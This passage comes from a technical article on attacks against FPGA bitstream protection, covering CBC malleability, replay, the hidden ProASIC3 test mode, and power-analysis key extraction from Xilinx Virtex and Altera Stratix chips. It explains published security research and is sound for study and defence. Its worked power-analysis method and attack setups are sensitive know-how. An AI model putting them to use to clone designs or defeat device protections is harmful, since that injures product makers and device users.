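# Attacks on FPGA bitstream encryption and authentication

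## What an FPGA bitstream is and how chips protect it

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip that users configure after manufacture by loading a bitstream, a file that describes the circuit they want. The same model can serve in a radio, a network switch or a factory controller, depending on the bitstream. Engineers use FPGAs in consumer electronics, aircraft, financial computing, military equipment and cloud data centres.

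The bitstream holds the whole design, so anyone who can read it can copy the product, and anyone who can replace it can change what the product does. Around 2000, the major vendors began to offer encrypted bitstreams, and they later added checks on where a bitstream comes from. Researchers have since broken these protections in several device families.

### Fabric, bitstream and configuration engine

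*JustSTART* (Ender, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) describes an FPGA as having two parts. One is the fabric, which holds the user's design and consists of a grid of small reprogrammable elements with switchable wiring between them. The basic element is the look-up table, a few bits of memory that hold the truth table of a logic function. Changing those bits can turn an AND gate into an OR gate. The fabric also contains one-bit storage elements called flip-flops, larger memory blocks and arithmetic units.

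The other part is the configuration engine, a fixed circuit that receives a bitstream, decrypts it if necessary, checks it and writes it into the fabric. Because users can reprogram only the fabric, fixing a flaw in the engine usually requires a new chip.

A bitstream mixes commands for the engine with data for the fabric. The commands write to the engine's registers, small memory cells that hold its settings and status. The data is by far the larger part and sets every look-up table and every switch in the wiring. A complete bitstream for a given chip has a fixed length, however simple the design. AMD's *7 Series FPGAs Configuration User Guide* (2023) lists lengths from about 4.3 million bits for the smallest chip to 447 million for one of the largest in the 7-series, a widely used family from Xilinx, which AMD bought in 2022.

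Vendors document most of the commands but usually keep secret which data bit controls which switch. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, describes how researchers usually recover this mapping. They generate many bitstreams with the vendor's own software, change one element at a time and compare the results. Two open-source projects, Project X-Ray and IceStorm, have published usable though incomplete maps for some chips. With such a map, someone who has an unencrypted bitstream can work back towards the circuit.

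Most FPGAs keep their configuration in static random-access memory (SRAM), which loses its contents when the power goes off, so the design must be loaded from outside each time the chip starts. Achronix's *Speedster7t Configuration User Guide* (2025), for example, describes a bitstream that the chip needs at every start. The bitstream usually comes from a flash memory chip on the same circuit board, though a microcontroller or a computer can also supply it. A minority of FPGA families avoid the reload by keeping the configuration in flash memory on the FPGA itself.

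FPGAs that reload their bitstream at every power-up are easy to update in the field, since replacing the file replaces the circuit. The reload also exposes the design, because an attacker can copy the flash memory or probe the board and record the bitstream as it passes. Drimer (2007), in *Authentication of FPGA Bitstreams*, called sending the bitstream at every power-up the most significant security shortcoming of these chips.

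### Ports and readback

A bitstream can enter a 7-series chip through several ports, three of which matter for attacks. JTAG is a standard test and programming port found on most boards. SelectMAP is a faster parallel port through which a processor on the board can load the FPGA. The internal configuration access port (ICAP) lets a running design reconfigure parts of its own FPGA. JTAG is the hardest to close off. Its pins are dedicated and always available, according to AMD's *7 Series Bitstream Settings*, whereas SelectMAP's pins are released for other uses after loading unless the developer keeps the port open.

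All three ports also carry data out of the chip. Readback, a debugging function, reads the loaded configuration from the fabric so that an engineer can confirm the design arrived intact or inspect the values in its flip-flops. The engine's registers are readable through the same ports.

Readback would defeat encryption because the fabric holds the design in decrypted form, so a 7-series chip blocks readback through JTAG and SelectMAP once it has loaded an encrypted bitstream. A running design can still use ICAP to read the configuration or load a partial bitstream, encrypted or not. The protection therefore also depends on the design, and AMD advises developers concerned about security not to connect ICAP to the chip's external pins.

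### Confidentiality and authenticity

Confidentiality means that an outsider cannot learn the design in the bitstream. Authenticity means that the chip loads only bitstreams made by the key holder. Either property can fail while the other holds, although people often assume that encryption provides both.

Drimer illustrates the difference between confidentiality and authentication with a hypothetical voting machine maker. A city that buys the machines wants to check the design for back doors, and the company wants the machines to run only its own design. The company therefore publishes the source code with an authentication tag, a short value computed from the finished bitstream and a secret key inside the FPGA. The city compiles the code itself, attaches the tag and loads the result. The design is not confidential, but only the company can produce an altered version with a valid tag.

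Suppose the company encrypts the bitstream and leaves out the tag. Outsiders can no longer read the design, but they can still change it because of how the encryption works.

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is the cipher that most modern FPGAs use. It scrambles a block of 128 bits under a secret key, and the same key reverses the process. A bitstream fills a great many such blocks, so the cipher needs a mode of operation, which is a rule for applying it to a long message. The 7-series uses cipher block chaining (CBC), in which each block depends on the one before it. Decryption follows this formula:

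Pᵢ = D(Cᵢ) ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁

Here Cᵢ is the i-th encrypted block, D is AES decryption under the secret key, and Pᵢ is the recovered block of the design. The sign ⊕ means exclusive-or, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The first block has no previous block, so the sender supplies a starting value called the initialization vector.

To illustrate the weakness with four-bit blocks, suppose D(C₂) is 1011 and C₁ is 0110, so P₂ is 1101. An attacker without the key flips the last bit of C₁, making it 0111. The chip now recovers 1100 for P₂, which differs from the original only in the last bit. P₁ turns into random bits, because the chip runs the altered C₁ through AES. An attacker who knows the original P₂ can change it to any value they like. Cryptographers call this property malleability. Drimer points out that an attacker might not even need to understand the design,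 because it could be enough to flip bits until some change disables a defence.

FPGAs have long used cyclic redundancy checks (CRCs) to catch accidental transmission errors, but CRCs do not prevent deliberate tampering, because they are simple linear functions that an attacker can forge. In *Report on the Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, written for the US standards institute NIST, Mouha and Dworkin (2023) describe how an early version of the SSH remote-login protocol relied on a CRC underneath its encryption, and how an attack defeated it. They conclude that CBC and similar modes also need a cryptographic integrity check.

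The usual check is a message authentication code (MAC), the kind of tag that Drimer's company attaches. Computing a valid MAC for a changed message is infeasible without the key. HMAC is a common way to build a MAC from a hash function, which condenses a message of any length into a short digest. In the 7-series, HMAC produces a 256-bit tag. AES in Galois/Counter Mode (AES-GCM) both encrypts the data and produces a tag, using a single key. Xilinx adopted it for UltraScale and UltraScale+, the families that followed the 7-series. AMD's *Encryption and Authentication* (2022) lists these families as needing no separate HMAC.

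Even if the tag scheme is flawless, an attacker can load an outdated bitstream. When a company replaces a bitstream to fix a security hole, the old version still carries a valid tag, so anyone who saved a copy can load it again. Drimer saw no way to prevent this replay on the FPGAs of 2007, because those chips kept no record from one configuration to the next.

### From the developer's computer to the running chip

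For a 7-series chip, protection begins in the vendor's design software. The software accepts two 256-bit keys, one for AES and one for HMAC, or generates them at random. It computes the HMAC tag over the unencrypted bitstream, then encrypts the bitstream, the tag and the HMAC key together. Only a short header stays unencrypted. It turns on the chip's decryptor and gives the length of the encrypted data that follows.

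Putting the HMAC key in the encrypted file means the chip does not have to store it. It also makes authenticity depend on confidentiality, because anyone who decrypts the file gets the HMAC key.

The developer, or a manufacturer acting for the developer, loads the AES key into the chip separately from the bitstream, through JTAG, the only port that accepts the key. The chip can store the key in either of two places. AMD's *Generating Encrypted and Authenticated Files for 7 Series Devices* describes an encrypted bitstream that contains an instruction selecting one of them.

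Battery-backed memory (BBRAM) holds the key as long as it has power from the board or a battery, and it draws so little current that a watch battery is enough. The developer can replace the key later, and a product can erase it on detecting tampering. The alternative is eFuse memory, a set of tiny links that the chip burns through with a strong current. It needs no battery, but nobody can erase or update the key. For that reason, Xilinx (2023) rates eFuse storage as less secure than BBRAM in an application note for the UltraScale families.

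The families also differ in whether a stored key can be read back. On the 7-series, a developer can read an eFuse key through JTAG to verify it, and must then burn another fuse to disable further reads. UltraScale chips don't allow either key store to be read, and only report whether the stored key matches a checksum.

Once the key is in place, the developer writes the encrypted bitstream to the board's flash memory. At power-up the chip fetches the bitstream, and the engine decrypts it, carries out its commands and loads the configuration data into the fabric. As it does this, the engine computes an HMAC tag, which it then compares with the one near the end of the file. If the tags match, the design starts. Otherwise, the engine either clears the chip and loads a fallback bitstream or disables the configuration interface until the next reset.

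In this sequence the engine acts on decrypted commands before checking that they are authentic. The Starbleed attack, which broke the protection on Xilinx 7-series chips in 2020, exploited that order. Other designs authenticate first. Microchip's *Bitstream Encryption and Authentication* describes a protocol in which the chip decrypts only data it has already authenticated.

By default, a 7-series chip that holds a key will still load an unencrypted bitstream after a reset, ignoring the key. The original design stays secret, but anyone with access to a port can replace it. To prevent this, the developer must burn a fuse that makes the external ports accept only bitstreams encrypted with the eFuse key.

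Customers have commercial reasons to leave that fuse unburned. Once it is burned, the chip is useless to anyone who loses the key. The chip also rejects AMD's own test bitstreams, so AMD does not accept it back for failure analysis. For the newer families, Xilinx recommends leaving the equivalent fuse unburned unless the customer's security requirements call for it. Some products may therefore not enforce authentication even though their chips support it.

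### Shared secrets and signatures

HMAC and AES-GCM are both forms of symmetric authentication. The chip checks a tag by computing it again, so it must hold the same secret used to create valid bitstreams. An attacker who extracts the secret from one chip can make bitstreams that every chip with the same key will load. A developer can limit the damage by giving each chip its own key, but then has to prepare a separate bitstream for each chip.

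For a signature, the developer instead generates a private key to sign the bitstream and a public key to verify it. UltraScale chips use RSA, a long-established signature method, with 2,048-bit keys. Nobody has published a practical way to compute a private key of that size from its public key. The bitstream carries the signature and the public key, and the chip's fuses store a hash of the public key so that an attacker can't substitute their own key pair.

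The private key never enters the chip, so an attacker who reads out every fuse and memory cell can recognise a valid bitstream but cannot sign one. The attacker must instead steal the signing key from the developer, tamper with the fuses, or exploit a mistake in how the engine carries out the check, since signatures do not prevent such mistakes.

With RSA switched on, an UltraScale engine stores the whole bitstream in the chip, verifies the signature, and only then decrypts it. This order keeps unauthenticated data away from the decryptor, which Xilinx presents as a defence against attacks on the decryptor itself.

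Although signatures are much stronger, vendors did not use them from the start, largely because they were slow and needed too much chip area. Drimer rejected public-key methods in 2007 for both reasons, and he thought manufacturers would not give up much area for authentication of any kind. In measurements he cites, even adding a large hash function to an AES circuit made it 4.4 times as big. Speed was still a concern in the UltraScale generation, where a chip can take up to three times as long to load a signed bitstream. RSA authentication on these chips also rules out compressed bitstreams and partial reconfiguration.

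UltraScale chips let the developer choose AES-GCM, AES with RSA, or RSA on an unencrypted bitstream. RSA alone would suit the voting machine whose design everyone may read. It would also improve on Drimer's scheme, because a city that extracted everything in its machines still could not sign a different design. Microchip, by contrast, documents a symmetric check with protections against key extraction.

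### Three attackers

How much this matters depends on who is attacking. *The Unpatchable Silicon* (Ender, Moradi and Paar, 2020) describes a common route for a remote intruder, who never touches the board. On many boards a microcontroller configures the FPGA, so someone who breaks into that microcontroller over a network gains both the bitstream and a port to load a new one. The intruder can then spy on the system, plant a back door or sabotage it.

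Attackers might also try to destroy the hardware with a bitstream that creates short circuits inside the chip. Ender and colleagues treat this as a real danger. Drimer thought it unlikely to work on most systems, because the board's power supply would collapse before the chip burned. Sound authentication stops all of these attacks, but an intruder can still start a load that fails and leaves the FPGA blank.

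A thief or competitor with one device usually wants the design, either to clone the product or to learn from it, so the defender's concern is confidentiality. This attacker can tap the board, measure the chip's power use or open its package in a laboratory, but may have only one chance if the product erases its key when it detects an intrusion. BBRAM makes this erasure possible, which justifies the battery it needs.

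An owner who wants the device to run something forbidden is harder to defend against. Owners can keep the chip for as long as they like, reach every port on it, and buy more units to practise on. They may not care whether the existing design stays secret. They need to defeat authentication, but only on their own hardware.

Drimer's voting-machine company faces this problem too. It sells a cheap and an expensive version of the same hardware, which differ only in the bitstream, and wants to stop customers from loading the expensive version's bitstream into the cheap machine. Drimer noted that the authentication key must then be permanent, since a customer could otherwise erase it and load any design. Easy erasure protects a product against thieves, but here it would help the machine's owner bypass the restriction. Most commercial practice does not treat the owner as an adversary, because the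 company that builds the product usually also chooses its keys and fuses.

A government could require reconfigurable hardware to load only designs that an approved body has signed. The main adversary would then be the chip's owner. Bitstream protections have often failed, so it is unclear whether such a rule could stop someone with physical access to the chip.

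## Encryption without authentication, and a hidden readback function, 2000 to 2012

The first FPGAs, from the mid-1980s, loaded unencrypted bitstreams. According to *Security for volatile FPGAs* (Drimer, 2009), a competent technician with a logic analyser, an instrument that records digital signals, can capture a bitstream on its way from the memory chip. FPGAs of the same model are identical, so the copy works in any of them. The copier has to reproduce the circuit board around the FPGA but does not need to understand the design. Copying is even easier for a factory hired to assemble the product, because it already has the bitstream and can build more units than the customer ordered.

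The secret bitstream format made designs hard to read but did not stop others from using them. In the late 1990s, the startup Clear Logic converted bitstreams that customers had generated with Altera's software into cheaper fixed-function chips with the same pin layout. Altera, then one of the two largest FPGA makers, sued. In 2001 a court barred Clear Logic from asking customers to use Altera's tools for this purpose, because doing so violated the software licence. Clear Logic closed in 2003. Legal action worked against a company that Altera could identify and sue, but Drimer doubted that it would deter copiers in countries that rarely enforce design rights.

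### Disabling readback

Readback gave attackers a second way to obtain the design. Someone who could read the configuration out of a running chip could add the missing header and commands and load the result into another device.

Drimer also described a subtler use of readback, against designs meant to detect copying. Altera and Xilinx both suggested such a scheme for chips without encryption. The design in the FPGA sends a random number to a companion chip on the board, and both compute a MAC of it with a shared key. If the MACs match, the design switches on. An attacker who controls the FPGA's clock can take a snapshot by readback just before the design switches on, advance the clock, and take another. Comparing many such pairs reveals which bits change after a match. The attacker then edits the bitstream so that those bits always hold the values they take after a match, and no longer needs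 the companion chip.

Vendors responded by disabling readback on protected chips. When a Xilinx FPGA of that period loaded an encrypted bitstream, it set several internal registers to block readback. If their values differed, it used the majority value. Lattice, a smaller vendor, also disabled readback when a developer used encryption. Altera's FPGAs did not support readback. Drimer thought an attacker who opened the package might in theory find the bits that disabled readback, but he knew of no evidence that anyone had.

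A disabled function still exists in the silicon, and someone may find a way to turn it back on. Omitting the function from the chip avoids that risk, but customers usually have to rely on the vendor's claim that it was omitted.

### The first encrypted families

Disabling readback does not protect a bitstream that crosses the board unencrypted, so vendors turned to encryption. Actel's 60RS family came first, but Actel put the same key in every chip. An encrypted bitstream copied from one product would run on any other 60RS, so the encryption could not prevent cloning, even though it could hide the design. Actel also put the key in every copy of its design software, where an attacker could find it by reverse-engineering the program.

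In 2000 Xilinx added a decryptor to its Virtex-II family and let developers choose their own keys, which the chip kept in battery-backed memory. The decryptor used Triple-DES, which applies the Data Encryption Standard three times. Encryption soon became a standard feature of expensive FPGAs, including Altera's Stratix II and Stratix III.

None of these families authenticated the bitstream. They relied on CRCs, which an attacker can forge. The Stratix chips had a setting that sent every bitstream through the decryptor, whatever its header specified, so an outsider's unencrypted design would come out as nonsense. But the setting did not stop someone from flipping chosen bits in a genuine encrypted bitstream.

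Confidence in these features was high. *Trusted Design in FPGAs* (2007) presents bitstream security as a way to turn trusting a fielded design into a problem that well-known cryptography already solves. On this view, an FPGA could even be safer than a custom chip, because the owner of a sensitive design never has to show it to the factory. The argument holds only if the chip keeps its key secret and applies the cryptography correctly.

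Little published evidence contradicted either assumption at the time. Drimer knew of no successful attack in which someone had opened a modern SRAM-based FPGA and probed its circuits. Researchers had recovered keys by measuring power use. But in the experiments he surveyed, they attacked cipher circuits they had loaded into the fabric themselves, often with nothing else running on the chip, so the results were weak evidence about the vendors' own decryptors.

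### Drimer's case for authentication

In a 2007 paper funded by Xilinx, Drimer tried to persuade vendors that encryption alone was not enough and argued that authentication often matters more. His later thesis gives the example of a bank's security module, the device that handles customers' PINs. A thief who decrypts its bitstream might build a competing product or find a weakness to exploit, but someone who can load an altered bitstream could see every PIN that passes through the module.

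Drimer then concluded that the configuration engine would have to perform the check. An attacker with access to the board could bypass a separate processor on it unless the whole system sat in a tamper-proof enclosure. A circuit in the fabric could not do the check, because that circuit would itself arrive in an unchecked bitstream.

The engine also had to decrypt and authenticate the bitstream in one pass. Several methods of combining encryption and authentication process the data twice, and the FPGAs of 2007 could not store a whole bitstream between passes. Sending the bitstream twice would not help, because an attacker could supply the genuine version for the check and an altered one for loading.

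His solution used two AES circuits in parallel. One decrypts the bitstream while the other computes a MAC over it, including the unencrypted header, so that an attacker cannot switch commands on or off. The engine starts the design if the MAC matches the tag in the file and clears the configuration otherwise.

Each circuit has its own key, so someone who learned only the decryption key still could not forge a tag. Xilinx's later 7-series chips lack this separation because their HMAC key is inside the encrypted bitstream. Drimer's design shares a weakness with those chips, since both process decrypted data before authentication is complete and delay only the design's startup until then.

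### Replay

A MAC shows that the key holder approved a bitstream, but not that the bitstream is still approved. Drimer's scheme therefore does not prevent replay of old versions, and a signature would not either, because it would also remain valid.

In *Confidentiality and Integrity of FPGA Bitstreams*, Badrignans, Elbaz and Torres show that none of the schemes then available for encrypting and authenticating bitstreams prevented this attack. They were concerned with equipment that manufacturers update remotely, such as satellites and set-top boxes. The attacker of a set-top box may well be its owner, who has good reason to restore an earlier version with an exploitable flaw.

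Cryptographers usually prevent replay in one of two ways. The receiver can keep a counter and reject any message with an old value, or it can send a fresh random number that the reply must include. Drimer's proposal for monitoring a voting machine during an election uses both. A control centre and the FPGA exchange MACs over a new random number and a counter that rises with each message, so a recorded reply would be rejected if replayed.

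Neither method works for a typical FPGA at power-up. The FPGA loses its counter when powered off, and the memory chip that supplies the bitstream cannot compute a response to a challenge. Storing the counter in ordinary memory on the board would not help, because an attacker could reset it along with the bitstream. Changing the key for each new version would block old versions, but a developer can do that only with battery-backed keys and would have to load a new key into every device.

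The chip needs a record of the current version that the attacker cannot rewrite. Drimer's thesis describes an update protocol, developed with Markus Kuhn, that works on some existing FPGAs. It keeps this record in separate non-volatile memory and relies on tamper-proofing where the chip lacks the necessary features. Vendors later began to build the protection into their chips. A feature list from Microsemi (2013) includes "back-tracking prevention", the company's name for version checking.

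### The hidden function in the ProASIC3

Flash-based FPGAs seemed to avoid most of these problems, since no bitstream crosses the board at power-up. Actel advertised this advantage for the ProASIC3, which it designed in 2002 and launched in 2005, according to eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries*. Actel, which Microsemi later bought, told customers that nobody could read the configuration back through JTAG or by any other method, even with every security setting off. It said a programmer could only send data to the chip to check whether it matched the stored configuration.

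The ProASIC3 also had three optional protections. An AES key let it accept encrypted updates. A secret called the Passkey blocked changes to the chip's contents and security settings. A permanent lock prevented any further programming.

Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge and Christopher Woods of Quo Vadis Labs chose the ProASIC3 for *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* (2012) because of these claims. They tested the A3P250 model, which has about 1.9 million configuration bits.

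Actel did not document the chip's JTAG commands, but its design software produced programming files that used them. The researchers learned the ordinary commands from those files and then tried the rest. They measured the length of the data register that each command selected, since an unused command selects only a one-bit placeholder. Many undocumented commands selected longer registers. Some held values that differed from chip to chip and that the researchers could not change, which suggested that the factory had written and locked them.

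To find out what the commands did, Skorobogatov and Woods measured the chip's power use while it carried them out. Different operations draw current in different patterns, so the researchers could sort the unknown commands by function. One command required an undocumented 128-bit key. The circuit that checked this key had the same strong defences against power measurement as the Passkey, which were much better than the AES decryptor's.

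Skorobogatov and Woods recovered the key with a more sensitive measuring technique that Quo Vadis Labs had patented. In their conference slides, they say this took 32 hours, compared with an estimated 2,000 years using standard laboratory equipment. The parts for their measuring hardware cost less than $100.

The key opened a factory test and debugging mode that made locked registers and read-only memory writable. Before they could read the design, the researchers had to work out what the bits in the control registers did, again from power measurements. They could then read the configuration, although the chip scrambled the order of its bits. Changing one input bit changed exactly one output bit, so they could undo the scrambling by trial and error.

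The test mode even exposed erased designs, because flash cells keep a faint trace of their old contents. Skorobogatov and Woods recovered a full configuration from an erased ProASIC3 by adjusting the voltage threshold between a 0 and a 1. Wiping the FPGA on capture would therefore not have protected a military product's design.

The researchers could also recover the design without the hidden mode. They could extract the AES key in a fraction of a second, which let them use the chip's matching function. They overwrote most of a row of memory with known values and guessed the few remaining bits until the chip reported a match. Overwriting destroys data, so they needed 50 chips with the same design, but they recovered all of it in a week. The ProASIC3 had a MAC meant to stop unauthorised writing, but it was weak enough to guess. They could also switch it off by editing the programming file,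 which means the chip did not enforce the check.

Skorobogatov and Woods found the same hidden mode in Actel's Igloo, Fusion and SmartFusion families. They warned that a worm carrying the key could attack such chips over a network. Once the key has been found in a laboratory, using it requires only access to the JTAG port. The warning therefore applies to boards on which a networked processor controls that port, and many boards have no such connection. In *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, Skorobogatov reports developing measures that make the attack slower and more expensive, but writes that only a new chip design can remove the flaw.

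### Backdoor or test feature

An early draft of the paper became public by accident on 28 May 2012, and news reports soon claimed that China had planted a backdoor in American military chips. Skorobogatov denied making this claim, and the published paper attributes the function to Actel. The researchers were partly responsible for the confusion, because an earlier letter to government officials, which Skorobogatov posted on the same page, described an American military chip "manufactured in China" and asked for funding to test more chips.

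People also misunderstood the word "military". The Register (2012) explained that it meant the chip was tested to work from −55°C to 125°C, not that it was designed to guard secrets.

The researchers had a better case that the function was deliberate. The hidden mode had its own key and expensive defences against power measurement, and names associated with its security fuses appeared in files that came with Actel's design software. Forgotten circuitry would be unlikely to have either. The researchers defined a backdoor as an undocumented way to get access to a system or its data, which does not require intent to spy.

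Robert Graham, who runs the security company Errata Security, accepted that the function existed but did not accept that it was malicious. In *Bogus story* (2012), he pointed out that chips routinely keep their debugging circuits after testing because removing them means changing the design. Protecting the dangerous commands with a key is a reasonable way to keep outsiders from using them. Graham guessed that the company knew about the function and thought of it as a debugging feature.

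Microsemi replied on 31 May. It denied that any designed feature would let someone bypass the user's security, according to Evertiq's *Microsemi refutes researcher claims* (2012). It said that an internal facility for factory testing and failure analysis was disabled in all shipped devices. On a chip that a customer had programmed, the facility could be unlocked only with the customer's own passcode, according to the part of the statement quoted in SecurityWeek's *Chinese Chip Maker Comments on Backdoor Found on Chip*. Microsemi said it could neither confirm nor deny the attack because it had not seen the researchers' equipment.

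The researchers answered the next day that the passcode protected the test mode only if the customer programmed a special fuse that Actel had not told customers about. They said they could recover the passcode in hours anyway. In a follow-up post, Graham (Errata Security, 2012) called Microsemi's reply as dishonest as Skorobogatov's claims, because it avoided the central point that the researchers had read back a configuration that Actel said nobody could read.

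The two accounts are closer than the argument suggests. Skorobogatov later wrote that Microsemi had reviewed the findings and confirmed that the function was the factory test interface. That supports the claim that Actel built it on purpose, but does not show that Actel meant to steal customers' designs. The extra work needed to get from the key to the configuration is evidence against that motive. Skorobogatov and Woods also found no mention of readback as a possibility in Actel's tools or documents. In 2020, Ender and colleagues called the finding a bug that might be a backdoor.

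The false assurance mattered more to customers than the motive. Manufacturers need a way to examine failed chips, and attackers can use the same circuits that give engineers access. Microchip, which now owns Microsemi, still describes the ProASIC3's configuration as "always read protected" in *Custom Security Levels*, part of its online documentation. Since 2012, a developer can take such a statement to mean only that the official tools offer no readback, because the chip may still have a circuit for it.

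## Extracting keys from power use and radiation, 2011 to 2021

Skorobogatov and Woods extracted the ProASIC3's AES key by measuring the chip's power use. The same kind of attack also worked on the SRAM-based FPGAs of Xilinx and Altera, which made up most of the market. In 2011 a group based mainly at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany recovered keys from a decryptor that Xilinx had built into its chips. Over the next five years the group recovered keys from several more chip families from both vendors.

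The researchers used side-channel attacks, which recover secrets by measuring the physical effects of a running circuit, such as its power use or the radiation it gives off. None of this work found a mathematical weakness in Triple-DES or AES.

### Correlation power analysis

A digital chip draws extra current when its transistors switch. A register bit causes a small pulse of current when it changes and almost none when it keeps its value. When a cipher circuit stores an intermediate result in a register, the current therefore depends on how many of the register's bits change, which is the Hamming distance between the old and new values.

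An attacker who taps the board knows every encrypted block that enters the decryptor. After the cipher's first step, each bit of the intermediate result depends on that block and a small part of the key, so correlation power analysis can test one part of the key at a time.

The attacker first records a trace, a measurement of the current over time, for each of many blocks. They then guess the value of one part of the key and calculate, for each block, how many bits would flip if the guess were right. They do this for every possible value and keep the guess whose predictions best match the measurements. They then use the same traces to find the next part of the key.

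A 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, too many to try, but an attacker who can test its 32 bytes separately needs only 32 × 256 = 8,192 guesses.

The usual measure of the match is Pearson's correlation coefficient:

ρ = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(pᵢ − p̄) / √( Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² )

Here hᵢ is the predicted number of flips for block i, pᵢ is the measured power, and h̄ and p̄ are their averages. The result is 1 if the predicted flips and measured power rise and fall together perfectly, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

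A toy example is a chip with a two-bit secret key. The chip combines each two-bit input with the key by exclusive-or, looks up the result in a public table, and stores the four-bit entry in a register it has just cleared to 0000. The table turns 00 into 1111, 01 into 0001, 10 into 0110 and 11 into 1000. Since the register starts at zero, the number of bits that flip equals the number of 1s in the entry, which is 4, 1, 2 and 1 respectively. The attacker sends all four inputs and measures the power in arbitrary units.

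| Input | Measured power | Flips if key is 00 | Flips if key is 01 | Flips if key is 10 | Flips if key is 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 72 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 01 | 58 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 89 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 11 | 61 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Correlation | | 0.42 | −0.76 | 0.99 | −0.66 |

For the guess 10, the predictions differ from their average of 2 by 0, −1, 2 and −1. The measurements differ from their average of 70 by 2, −12, 19 and −9. The products of these pairs add up to 59, and the formula's denominator is √(6 × 590), or about 59.5. The correlation is 0.99, so the key is almost certainly 10.

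Four traces are enough here because the example has hardly any noise. In a real FPGA, many other circuits switch at the same moment, so even the right guess may reach a correlation of only 0.1 or less. Wrong guesses also correlate by chance, typically at around 1/√N for N traces, so the attacker has to collect traces until the right guess stands out.

Hettwer, Leger and colleagues (2021), in *Side-Channel Analysis of the Xilinx Zynq UltraScale+ Encryption Engine*, use a textbook rule of thumb for how many that takes. For correlations up to 0.2, it is

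N ≈ 28/ρ²

An attacker needs 700 traces if the correlation is 0.2, 2,800 if it is 0.1, 11,200 if it is 0.05 and 280,000 if it is 0.01. With that many traces, the correlation for the right guess is about five times the typical chance correlation. Halving the correlation quadruples the number of traces needed, so a chip designer can defend a key by weakening the signal or by limiting how many different blocks the chip will process under one key.

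### Triple-DES in the Virtex-II Pro

*On the Vulnerability of FPGA Bitstream Encryption against Power Analysis Attacks* (Moradi, Barenghi and colleagues, 2011) describes the first published attack on the decryptor of a commercial FPGA. The attack targeted Xilinx's Virtex-II Pro, which decrypts its bitstream with Triple-DES under three 56-bit keys. A draft of the paper, *Read The Free Bitstream*, describes the experiment in detail and reports that Xilinx had claimed this encryption could withstand most attacks even by well-funded intelligence agencies.

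The researchers started with no knowledge of how the decryptor worked internally. They used a circuit board designed for power measurements, put a resistor in the supply line to the chip's core, and recorded the voltage across the resistor while a microcontroller sent in a bitstream through JTAG. Traces from an encrypted bitstream showed a burst of activity that was missing from traces of an unencrypted one. A strong 295 MHz oscillation, which they suspected came from the processor core built into the same chip, obscured the burst's shape. After they removed the oscillation with a digital filter, three DES operations became visible, each lasting 217 nanoseconds.

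The researchers also had to know what the decryptor stored and when, so that they could predict bit flips. They loaded keys they had chosen, which let them calculate every intermediate value, and tested different assumptions about the circuit against 50,000 traces. DES processes a block in 16 rounds. They found clear correlation peaks for the flips between the results of successive rounds, each peak slightly later than the one before. This suggested that a register stored the result of one round per clock cycle. Other attackers can skip this work because every chip of the same model has the same circuit.

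A desktop computer then recovered all three keys in about three minutes. The first round of DES uses 48 bits of the key in eight groups of six, so each group has only 64 possible values and took less than four seconds to find. The second round gives the remaining bits. Once the researchers knew the key for the first DES operation, they could calculate the input to the next one and repeat the procedure.

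The attack needed at least 25,000 traces. The chip's 560,700-byte bitstream contained about 70,000 blocks, so powering up the chip once gave the attacker nearly three times as many traces as necessary. Repeated power-ups add no new blocks, but averaging the measurements reduces the noise. The chip was one of the smallest in its family, and larger ones have longer bitstreams.

Keeping the key in battery-backed memory does not prevent the attack, because the chip and the battery stay in place. The attacker only has to insert the measuring resistor and remove some capacitors that smooth the supply voltage. Moradi and colleagues estimated that someone with this expertise and a basic laboratory could recover the keys in less than an hour. An oscilloscope with a modest rate of 100 million samples per second was fast enough.

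### AES in the Virtex-4 and Virtex-5

Xilinx's next families, the Virtex-4 and Virtex-5, used AES with a 256-bit key. Moradi, Kasper and Paar (2012) broke this encryption in *Black-Box Side-Channel Attacks Highlight the Importance of Countermeasures*, again with measurements from a single power-up.

This attack needed far more computing because of how AES mixes data. A round of AES decryption passes each of the block's 16 bytes through a fixed table and then mixes the bytes in groups of four, so every bit in the register after the first round depends on four bytes of the key. The attacker has to guess all four together, which means testing 2³², or about 4.3 billion, values instead of 64. AES also derives a separate 128-bit key for each round. An attacker needs two successive round keys to reconstruct the full 256-bit key, which takes eight of these searches.

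The researchers ran these searches on four graphics processors. *Improved Side-Channel Analysis Attacks on Xilinx Bitstream Encryption* (Moradi and Schneider, 2016) reports that they recovered the full key in 4.5 hours with 60,000 traces. An earlier report on the same research, The Register's *Military chip crypto cracked with power-analysis probe* (2011), gave six hours for the Virtex-4 and up to nine for the Virtex-5. By any of these figures, moving from Triple-DES to AES-256 raised the attacker's computing time from minutes to hours. The Register also noted that manufacturers normally put the same key in every unit of a mass-produced product, so an attacker needs to measure only one.

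Makers of bank cards and pay-TV cards already used countermeasures against power analysis, but FPGA vendors had not thought them necessary. One common countermeasure is masking, in which the circuit combines every intermediate value with a fresh random number. The attacker doesn't know this number, so they can't predict the bit flips from a key guess. Masking makes a cipher circuit larger, and attackers can sometimes defeat it by combining measurements from several moments, but it would have stopped the attacks on the Virtex chips as published.

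### Secret schemes in Altera's Stratix chips

Altera's encrypted FPGAs were harder to attack because the company did not publish how its encryption worked. Altera was confident in their security. *Design Security in Stratix III Devices*, a 2007 industry article from Design & Reuse, mentions that external security consultants reviewed the Stratix III's protection during its design.

The developer also enters two keys in Altera's design software, Quartus II. A proprietary function turns them into the real AES key that the chip uses, as Embedded Computing Design's *FPGAs with built-in AES* explains for the Stratix III.

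Such secrecy hinders power analysis because the attacker must know exactly what enters the cipher. If they get the bit order or the starting value wrong, all their predictions are wrong and the correct key guess doesn't stand out. But Quartus II has to produce files that the chip can decrypt, so it contains the whole scheme. The Bochum researchers reverse-engineered the software and reconstructed the encryption format and the key derivation function.

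The derivation function did not protect the design once the researchers understood the scheme. Power analysis recovers the key that the AES circuit uses, so an attacker can decrypt the bitstream without knowing what the developer entered.

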